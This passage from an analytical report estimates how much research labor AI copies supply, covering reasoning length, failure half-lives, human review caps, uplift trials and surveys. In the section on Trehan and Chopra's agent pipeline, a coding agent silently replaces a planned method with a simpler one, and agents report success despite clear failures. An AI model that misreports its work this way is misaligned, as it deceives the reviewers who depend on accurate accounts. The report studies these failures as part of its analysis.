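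More recent evidence is indirect. If a lab spends 15% of its research budget on inference, a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 implies that each point on the index adds about 2% to 5% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculated 9% per point from engineers' reports, which is at least about twice as much. They think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, which would explain some of the gap. The formula could also underestimate the effect, because it leaves out the tasks that only a better model can do.

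### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A lab can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer. Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting had the highest score of 74 models on the Artificial Analysis index, 65 against a median of 40. It wrote 275 million tokens during the test, compared with a median of 73 million. Each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54, the highest cost of any model tested. It is unclear how much of the lead came from longer reasoning, since Fable 5.2 is also a stronger model than most of the others.

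Longer reasoning has to improve the work a lot to be worthwhile, because it slows each copy down. A model that writes four times as many tokens per task takes four times as long. The chips still run the same number of copies, but each is a quarter as fast, so its work has to be four times as good to make up for the delay. Switching to a larger model that uses four times as much compute per token, at the same speed, cuts the number of copies to a quarter. At λ = 0.6, the larger model's work has to be only 4^0.6, or 2.3, times as good to make up for the lost copies.

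Longer reasoning does not help on some tasks. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that in machine translation the extra tokens raised costs substantially and lowered a standard quality score by slightly more than one percentage point. The extra tokens are more useful in research. With α = 0.5, the 1.38-fold gain in compute efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn got from longer thinking would raise the pace of progress by 17%, while spending the extra 53% it cost on more copies would raise it by 14%. This difference is too small to matter given the uncertainty in the estimate.

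Repeated sampling means having the model attempt the same task several times and keeping the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries, which limits the gain from repeated attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving every task would solve 65% of tasks in ten independent attempts at each. A model with a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest has the same average success rate, but it would solve only 45% in ten attempts and could never solve more than half. The lab also has to recognize which attempts succeeded.

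Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of inference and experiments. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so exactly where it levels off is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a lab that has reached this plateau should spend its next dollar on a better model or another problem, because more attempts by the same model will add little.

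### Easy checks and slow experiments

The best mix depends on how much it costs to check an answer. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10% of attempts at $1 each, and a large one solves it in 40% of attempts at $10 each. If checking is free, a solution costs $10 on average from the small model and $25 from the large one. If checking an attempt costs $20, a solution costs $210 from the small model and $75 from the large one. The large model is cheaper per solution once a check costs more than $2.

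Within AI research, Cunningham and colleagues expect checking results to take few resources for work such as making models run more efficiently, where a test can measure the gain directly, but many resources for new model architectures. A lab would therefore want many copies that each use little compute for the first kind of work, and fewer, more able copies for architecture research.

Slow experiments reduce the value of speed. If a copy spends half its research cycle waiting for results, running the copy 2.5 times as fast shortens the whole cycle by a factor of only 1.43. If fast mode also doubles the price per token, it increases labor on a fixed budget only when λ is below 0.34. The example lab's λ is 0.6, so switching to fast mode would reduce its labor by about a quarter.

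The same delays make longer reasoning and larger models more attractive, because the extra time they take matters less. In the earlier example of a copy that works for 16 minutes and then waits 16 hours for a training run, tripling its thinking time would lengthen the cycle by only 3%. The lab would still pay for three times as many tokens, but even a small improvement in the copy's choice of experiments could be worth more than the lost half hour.

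## Subtracting errors, checking and human attention

The example lab's figure of 231 times its original labor includes everything the copies attempt. Some of that work will be wrong, and finding the errors takes tests, more AI labor or people's time. To estimate net labor, meaning work the lab can build on, a forecaster has to subtract both the failed work and the effort spent finding it.

### How success falls with task length

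Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. We would expect this pattern if a long task is a chain of steps, one failed step ruins the whole task, and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake.

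Suppose the example lab's copies have a half-life of 8 hours, so they succeed at 92% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 3% of 40-hour tasks. If the lab assigns 8-hour tasks and knows at once which attempts failed, it needs two attempts per success on average. Its labor falls by half, to about 115 times the original, and software progresses at 11 times its original speed instead of 15 times.

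Checking along the way avoids most of this loss. A copy that tests its work every hour, and redoes only the hour that failed, needs 8.7 hours to finish an eight-hour task. It would need 16 hours if it tested only at the end and had to redo the whole task after each failure. A 40-hour task would take 44 hours with hourly tests and 1,280 hours with testing only at the end.

This arithmetic assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%.

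The constant rate also fits METR's tasks less well than it first seemed to. It implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be only a quarter to a sixth. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalyzed the data with a formula that lets the rate change:

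chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the same as before. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a half-life of 8 hours, the two versions give:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task | 92% | 82% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 3% | 16% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

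The last row is the least certain. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the task length at 99% reliability about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that we don't know how long a task agents can do with that reliability, although much useful work needs it.

The failure rate can appear to fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they go. If easy and hard tasks each have their own constant failure rate, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones, so the combined curve looks as if the rate were falling. Zhao proves that a curve with k below 1 is compatible even with a failure rate that rises within every task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Across its 10,664 runs, a constant rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to some length and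 then failed abruptly.

Steps can also get harder when they belong to a longer task. In four preregistered experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and found lower accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. A forecaster should therefore measure success at the task length the lab plans to use, because a 92% success rate on one-hour tasks is weak evidence about a week-long project.

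### Failures that nobody notices

A failed task wastes one attempt if a test catches the failure, but it can also ruin later work if nobody catches it. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks fail, tests catch 15 of the failures, and the other five enter the lab's codebase or its record of established results. If each of those five ruins ten later tasks before someone finds it, the lab loses 15 tasks to the caught failures and 55 to the missed ones.

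Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe failures of the second kind in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They built a chain of six AI agents to take machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper, with a separate coding agent running the experiments. Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI as first author.

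In one failed attempt, the coding agent hit time limits after 1% of the training steps and replaced the planned method with a simpler one. A lab that didn't notice would have recorded a result about a method it never tested. Agents also went ahead with comparisons when the baseline, the existing method they were trying to beat, performed 95% below its published level. They often reported success despite clear failures. The AI evaluator could miss these failures because it relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs.

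Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025, ran most ideas only once and didn't measure how often each problem occurred, so their study can't show how often today's agents fail. It is more useful as a list of errors that ordinary software tests wouldn't catch, since the substituted code ran without trouble.

### The cap set by human reviewers

The obvious protection is to have people check everything. Suppose the lab keeps its 1,000 researchers as full-time reviewers. Each submission represents 8 hours of human work, takes 1 hour to review and has a 50% chance of acceptance. In an eight-hour day the reviewers get through 8,000 submissions and accept 4,000, worth 32,000 hours of work. That is what 4,000 researchers would do in a day, or 4 times the original labor. In general:

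maximum accepted labor = reviewers' labor × (acceptance rate × task value / review time)

The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula. At 30 times human speed, 267 copies are enough to keep all 1,000 reviewers busy, and the other 29,733 add nothing. With α = 0.5, progress is at most twice as fast as before, compared with 15 times as fast without checking.

The formula already covers rework if corrected submissions need another full review and have the same chance of acceptance, but it leaves out the time people spend writing assignments and answering questions. If that takes another hour per submission, the cap falls to 2. This time matters because people at OpenAI often had to step in even on tasks that its agents completed. Human teams run into similar limits. One experienced technical lead doubted that any team they had led was more than five times as productive as they were when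 working alone, and used this to argue that a tenfold gain from AI assistants was implausible.

Longer assignments could raise the cap because each review covers more work, but they fail more often and may take longer to review. The next table uses the constant failure rate with a half-life of 8 hours and assumes that reviewers accept all successful work and reject the rest.

| Task length | Accepted | Cap if every review takes 1 hour | Cap if a review takes an eighth of the task's length |
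|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 40 hours | 3% | 1.3 | 0.3 |

When the cap is below 1, people would get more done by doing the research themselves. If every review takes an hour, the best task length is about 11.5 hours, and the cap is only 4.2. A half-life of 40 hours would raise the best possible cap to 21. If review time grows with task length instead, the lab should hand out short tasks, and the cap can't exceed 8 however reliable the copies become.

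The formula assumes that nothing can replace human review. Tadepalli's model of research tasks relaxes this assumption. The lab needs two hours of review for each accepted eight-hour task, which in his model corresponds to a quarter of research tasks being human-only. If plentiful AI work can't make up for scarce human work at all, the ceiling is again 4. With his central value for substitution between tasks, it is 35, still far below 231. A ceiling of 35 would be reasonable if extra testing by the copies let people review less thoroughly without letting more errors through.

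### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A lab with 29,733 idle copies would use some of them to review submissions before people do. Suppose these reviewers reject 80% of the bad submissions and none of the good ones. Out of 100 submissions, people then receive 50 good ones and 10 bad ones, so the acceptance rate rises to 83% and the cap rises from 4 to 6.7. Perfect screening would raise the cap only to 8, because people would still spend an hour on each submission they receive.

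To raise the cap above 8, people have to let some work through unread, which makes shared errors dangerous. Suppose copies can't recognize 40% of the failures, whether they are writing or reviewing. Then 20 of the 50 bad submissions get through along with the 50 good ones, however many copies review them. If people inspect one in ten of these 70 submissions, the cap rises to 57, but more than a quarter of the work the lab relies on is wrong. To catch the errors that copies miss, the lab would need different models, checks against raw data, or human reviewers.

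The evidence that AI reviewers share authors' errors is mostly indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that different models often give the same wrong answer. In the one project that Trehan and Chopra completed, the AI evaluator didn't flag faulty output until a person stepped in. Two of the conference's three AI reviewers did better, giving the paper the same borderline score as the human reviewer and pointing out similar limits. The third recommended a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses. One paper can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a lab shouldn't let a single AI reviewer approve work.

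### How often maintainers would accept AI code

The best evidence on acceptance rates comes from software projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge a change. Automated tests overstate how much AI-written code maintainers would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR. In the largest, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

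That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes METR gave them, all of which the projects had already merged. If reviewers in the example lab were equally strict, copies whose work was as good as those merged changes would raise the cap only to 5.4. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't revise their work after feedback as a human contributor would, so METR's result probably understates what current agents could get merged.

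Newer models face a harder test in FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. Maintainers of well-known projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for quality. In one task, the agent had to send all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long message through it and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have affected only that first line, separating it from the rest of the message.

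Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code. When the benchmark launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These scores are a lower bound on the share of acceptable solutions, not a merge rate, because an acceptable solution can score less than 100%. That share is at least 49% for Fable 5.2, so the 50% in the example is a fair starting point for difficult work, and possibly a low one. The standard for research code may also be lower. Nobody has to maintain a script that runs one experiment, so clumsy style matters less than in a shared codebase, though a wrong measurement matters just as much.

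### Work that is cheap to check

Some research needs almost no human review because a computer can measure the result. In FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, the developers delete the code for the main contribution of a published computer science paper, and an agent has five hours to write something better. The original code still runs on the paper's own test cases, so the comparison is automatic. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code in 28 of 48 tasks. The 20 failures used computing power but very little human attention.

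Making a training program faster or writing more efficient code for chips is similar, provided the test also confirms that the output is still correct. Formal mathematics may be the clearest case, because a proof checker can verify every step and people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Anthropic reports that the latest Claude models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

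Checking takes a lot of work when the question itself could be wrong. A reviewer of a new training method has to judge whether the comparison was fair, whether the gain is larger than chance variation and whether it would hold in a much bigger model. Testing the method in a bigger model may require another large experiment, so checking can use experiment compute as well as people's time. Negative results are also hard to check, because a bug can produce the same disappointing number as a bad idea. Trehan and Chopra's agents ran one study with a single random seed, which left no way to tell a real effect from luck, and none of the AI evaluators objected.

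If research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the cap depends on the share of tasks that people have to review. If every task needs an hour of review, the cap is 4. If only a tenth of tasks do, the cap is 40, and progress can be at most 6.3 times as fast as before.

### Can AI take over the checking?

The main objection to the review cap is that models will learn to check work as well as produce it. The lab has a strong incentive to make this happen, since it can use thousands of otherwise idle copies to save a little human time. Copies could rerun every experiment, look for flaws in each result and write a short explanation for the reviewer. If this cut a review from an hour to six minutes without lowering the acceptance rate, the cap would rise from 4 to 40.

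Some evidence suggests that AI can find errors people have missed. When Cognition prepared FrontierCode 2.0, human and automated reviewers often found problems in code that the original projects had merged. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the merged version. One agent found a security flaw in a project's code, and Cognition's staff confirmed the flaw and reported it to the maintainers. OpenAI also finds that flaws in coding benchmarks are easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

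FrontierCode's grading is largely automatic. To check whether an agent wrote meaningful tests, the system runs them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. Other programs check that the agent changed only what it needed to, and a language model judges the style. But this works because maintainers spent 40 hours per task deciding what to check. A benchmark can reuse those criteria for every new model, while a lab does most research tasks once. Automated checks can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests written for one solution may reject others that are equally good, which wastes sound work and lowers the acceptance rate.

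Review doesn't yet seem to be stopping the labs from speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which need the least human checking.

The example lab would need far more automation than any of these cases demonstrates. If all 30,000 copies worked on eight-hour tasks, they would produce 900 submissions a day for each of the 1,000 reviewers, who could spend 32 seconds on each. If reviewers instead spent an hour on each submission they checked, machines alone would have to approve or reject more than 99% of the work.

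## Checking the estimate against measured effects of AI tools

No lab has replaced its researchers with AI, so nobody can compare the example lab's 231-fold gain in labor with a measured one. But people already use AI tools at work, and a method that converts AI's help into labor should roughly match the effects of those tools before anyone trusts it for a fully automated lab. Uplift, the gain in a person's output from using AI tools, has been hard to measure. In one trial people were slower with AI, while one lab's engineers now produce eight times as much code as they used to.

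### Randomized trials

Randomized trials give the strongest evidence because they randomly assign who uses AI for which task. The early trials are mostly outdated. For example, Cui and colleagues' 2024 company trials tested assistants that suggest code to a programmer, whereas today's agents write, run and correct code themselves.

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading coding model. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. According to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, people predicted beforehand that AI would make the work 24 to 40% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

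Some of the lost time was probably avoidable. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial. The developer also often had to fix the same small violations of coding conventions, which better standing instructions for the AI would have prevented.

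METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The last column of the table converts the change in time into a speed, where 1 means no effect.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time per task | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
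| 16, first trial | early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 of the same, second trial | late 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new, second trial | late 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group.

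The missing tasks could change the result a lot. Suppose 100 tasks would each take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. The true saving is 31%, but if developers leave out the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but that the trial still probably understates the gain. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took. The second trial is therefore decent evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 is over, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gain has become.

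### What happened at firms

Larger studies compare firms that adopted AI at different times. They can't rule out other differences between the firms, but they cover far more people and follow the work until it is finished. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (packages of code changes sent for review). The number of finished work items hardly rose, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The items don't seem to have become bigger either, and review absorbed part of the extra code.

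These effects are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely used the tools, so heavy users probably gained more. Chen and Stratton place their estimates for code at the low end of the range found in earlier work, including the trials by Cui and colleagues.

A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found much larger effects on coding, with a similar drop-off at later stages. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores got more releases, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

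People may also use AI to do the same work more carefully, which a count of finished items doesn't measure. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents joined their projects. Their coding effort stayed about the same, but they wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more. Their code reviews became quicker and less detailed, but so did reviews in projects without agents, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed that change to the agents.

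### Surveys

Surveys are cheaper and more recent than trials, and a lab can survey its own staff. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed and value (how much more useful work people produced because of AI). The median answer was 3 times for speed, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. For one of these value questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected a median of 2.5 times for March 2027.

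The sample is not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to finish a long questionnaire. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

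Two of METR's survey questions bear directly on the conversion. One asked how many months people would have needed to produce last month's value without AI. The other asked how many copies of themselves, also working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The parallel discount applies to copies but not to extra months, so with λ = 0.6, someone who would have needed two months should have asked for 3.2 copies. METR expected the answers about copies to be larger but found no clear difference. The discount may be small for one person's work, but it seems more likely that people didn't think very carefully about the question, since the survey was long and many respondents complained of fatigue.

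Anthropic's staff reported bigger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes the answers as widely spread, with a geometric mean of around 4. In an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff gave an average estimate of about 2.5 times. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind.

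The fourfold figure could mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts with a literal reading, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between having AI and having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. At λ = 0.6, that speedup is equivalent to having ten times the staff. The post's own low-confidence guess is a speedup of about 1.55 times for all research work and 1.75 times for engineering alone. If the literal reading were true, the post's median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would move from four years away to 1.3 years.

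Another reading is that the median employee would take four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI. That is easier to believe and implies much less labor, since employees do some of those tasks only because AI made them easy. Anthropic did ask about projects people would have worked on anyway, but respondents to a quick poll have little reason to separate those from work they took on because of AI.

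A forecaster could try to correct such answers using METR's first trial. The developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but their true speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by that factor reduces METR's range for value to between 0.9 and 1.3, and Anthropic's figure to 2.7. The correction is crude, because nobody has measured whether people with another year of practice misjudge their speed as much. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project weighed the trials against Anthropic's poll and a private estimate of 1.7 times for all research labor, and set his median for coding at 2 times.

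### Eight times as much code

Activity records avoid the problem of people misjudging their own speed. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026) report that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The number had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, so AI is the obvious cause even without a comparison group. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

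Kwa uses this figure to estimate that researchers became 2.83 times as productive. The estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for researchers' other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will spend less time coding as coding gets faster and more time on their other work, so their coding must have sped up about 23-fold to produce 8 times the lines. If it substitutes well, they will spend more of the day coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough. Kwa gets an overall productivity gain of 2.75 times in the first case and 2.91 times in the second.

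Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the lines of code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in output per person to 4.4-fold, and the gain to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise than that. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, yet output rose to 8 times that level by mid-2026. His central estimate of the gain is about 2.5.

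Evidence from firms suggests a lower number. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that 2.8 times the coding activity went with 1.3 times the releases. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, compared with the 0.5 Kwa uses, and would mean that 8 times the code produces 1.7 times the output. This may be too low for a lab, because releasing a product takes steps that a research experiment doesn't, but it is close to Redwood Research's guess.

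### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from changes in what people work on. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value. If people divide their time sensibly, then:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The uplift from the same AI tool depends on how it is measured. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing documents and half writing code, and AI makes coding five times as fast. Work that used to take a day now takes 0.6 of a day, an uplift of 1.67. If the engineer still codes for half the day, a day's work with AI would have taken 3 days without it, an uplift of 3. The gain in value lies between the two, at 2.24 if documents and code combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights.

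Tasks that people take on only because AI made them quick, which METR calls Cadillac tasks, can greatly widen this gap. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, their uplift on new tasks is at least 3.9, even if the website is nearly worthless. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly worth having, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on them, so it presumably valued them at less than four years of an engineer's time.

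The same problem affects estimates of how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how much engineering effort contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have needed to produce the same output without AI. Epoch treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because the contributors would have built less or built something else if they hadn't had AI.

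METR's ranking holds only if people know where AI helps them. The developers in the first trial didn't, so they could have moved time toward tasks where AI was slowing them down. People may also choose AI-assisted coding because it is more fun. In either case, the gain in value could be lower than the uplift on old tasks.

### From a task speed-up to labor

A forecaster who has a speed-up for certain tasks still needs to convert it into a gain for the whole job. Let f be the fraction of working time that went to those tasks before AI, and s the number of times faster they go now. Amdahl's law, with s in place of the number of workers, then gives:

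output = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If 40% of the work goes 4 times as fast, a day's work takes 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of a day, and output rises by a factor of 1.43. With several kinds of work, the total time is the sum of each one's original share of time divided by its speed-up. If another 20% of the work went twice as fast, the total would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6 of a day, and output would rise by a factor of 1.67.

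Before AI took over, the example lab's 1,000 researchers with a 1.43-fold uplift would have supplied the labor of 1,430, with no parallel discount.

The speed-up has to count all the human time a task takes, including writing instructions and fixing the result, as it did in METR's trials. If tasks like those in the second trial make up 40% of a job, the returning developers' 18% time saving raises total output by only 8%.

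The share of time has to come from data collected before people used AI, because diaries kept today record a different mix of tasks. If people now spend 40% of their time on work that AI makes 4 times as fast, a day's work would have taken 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 days without AI. This factor of 2.2 is the uplift on the new mix of tasks, and a forecaster who enters it as labor overstates the gain.

The speed-up should also be typical of all the work in f. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for a task by 80%. METR thinks 17% is too high because people choose to ask Claude about the parts of their job where it helps. For example, someone may translate a simple paragraph five times as fast with Claude but a legal contract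 no faster, although both count as translation.

The formula can also test claims. Since output can't rise above 1/(1 − f), a fourfold gain on old tasks requires AI to speed up at least three-quarters of people's previous work. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, the gain could not exceed 2. Under the same assumptions, Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 would require coding to go about 3.4 times as fast, which is believable. Allowing people to change their mix of tasks loosens the limit, but under Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula a fourfold gain would still take 16 times as much code.

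### What today's figures can calibrate

Most of the evidence is consistent with the tools of early 2026 giving an uplift of 1.3 to 2.5 on a researcher's whole job, and 1.5 to 2 seems the most reasonable part of that range. Today's tools are better, so the current figure is probably higher. A forecasting model that gives 1.1 or 5 for early 2026 needs a good explanation.

Passing this check says little about a fully automated lab, because very different situations can produce the same uplift:

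| Share of work AI speeds up | Speed-up on that work | Uplift now | Uplift if that work became instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | unlimited | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.43 | 2.5 |

A lab that knows only its total uplift can't tell which row of the table describes it, so it can't predict how much a faster model would add. To tell, it needs records of the time spent on each type of work before and after it adopted AI tools.

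The range in the table is small compared with the increase in output as AI takes over the last human tasks. Suppose AI does its part of the work 231 times as fast as people did. Output doubles if that part is half the job, rises 9.6-fold if it is 90%, and rises 70-fold if it is 99%. It rises 231-fold only if AI does the whole job. The data all come from people who still do a large part of the job themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

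Uplift figures also barely measure research taste, since people were still choosing the projects. Anthropic has tested taste separately, using 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. A judge that could see how each session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither percentage should be converted into labor, because the value of a better direction depends on how much work it saves, and the percentages only measure how often a suggestion was better.

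Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to measuring autonomous labor. Two researchers spent about a week studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. AI agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours. But we can't tell how many researchers would match the agents, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 97%, or whether they would have reached it at all. People also chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

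### A study that would measure the missing quantity

The missing quantity is the amount of human labor that would achieve as much as a given group of AI researchers on whole projects. To measure it, a lab could first choose a set of week-long research problems with results that reviewers can grade, and assign them at random to teams of one, two, four or eight people, with the same experiment compute for every team. The grades would show how much more people achieve as labor is added. The lab would then give groups of AI agents problems from the same set and find which size of human team did equally well.

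The design could also separate the parts of the conversion by giving some AI groups more copies, others the same number of copies running faster, and others a newer model. Comparing these groups would give λ, as well as the values of serial speed and ability in one unit. Cunningham and colleagues ask for some of this data, including the returns to spending on people, agents and mixed teams.

The lab could let the human teams use a model from a year earlier, to avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. People would accept that more easily than working without AI. The unit would then be a researcher with that model, however, and the lab would have to convert it using older uplift data. Choosing the problems before assigning them would prevent people from holding back the ones where AI helps most. Reviewers should not know who did the work.

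The study would be expensive, but a large lab could afford it. Suppose the time to solve a problem typically varies by a factor of two in either direction. The lab would then need about 46 problems for each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference between two kinds. If each problem takes a week, this would require 46 weeks of researcher time for one-person teams and about seven years for eight-person teams. Week-long problems would still not test the choice of a research agenda. The lab could extend the study to hundreds of AI copies by giving them more inference compute, but human teams large enough to match them would soon cost too much.

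## Stating the result as a progress multiplier

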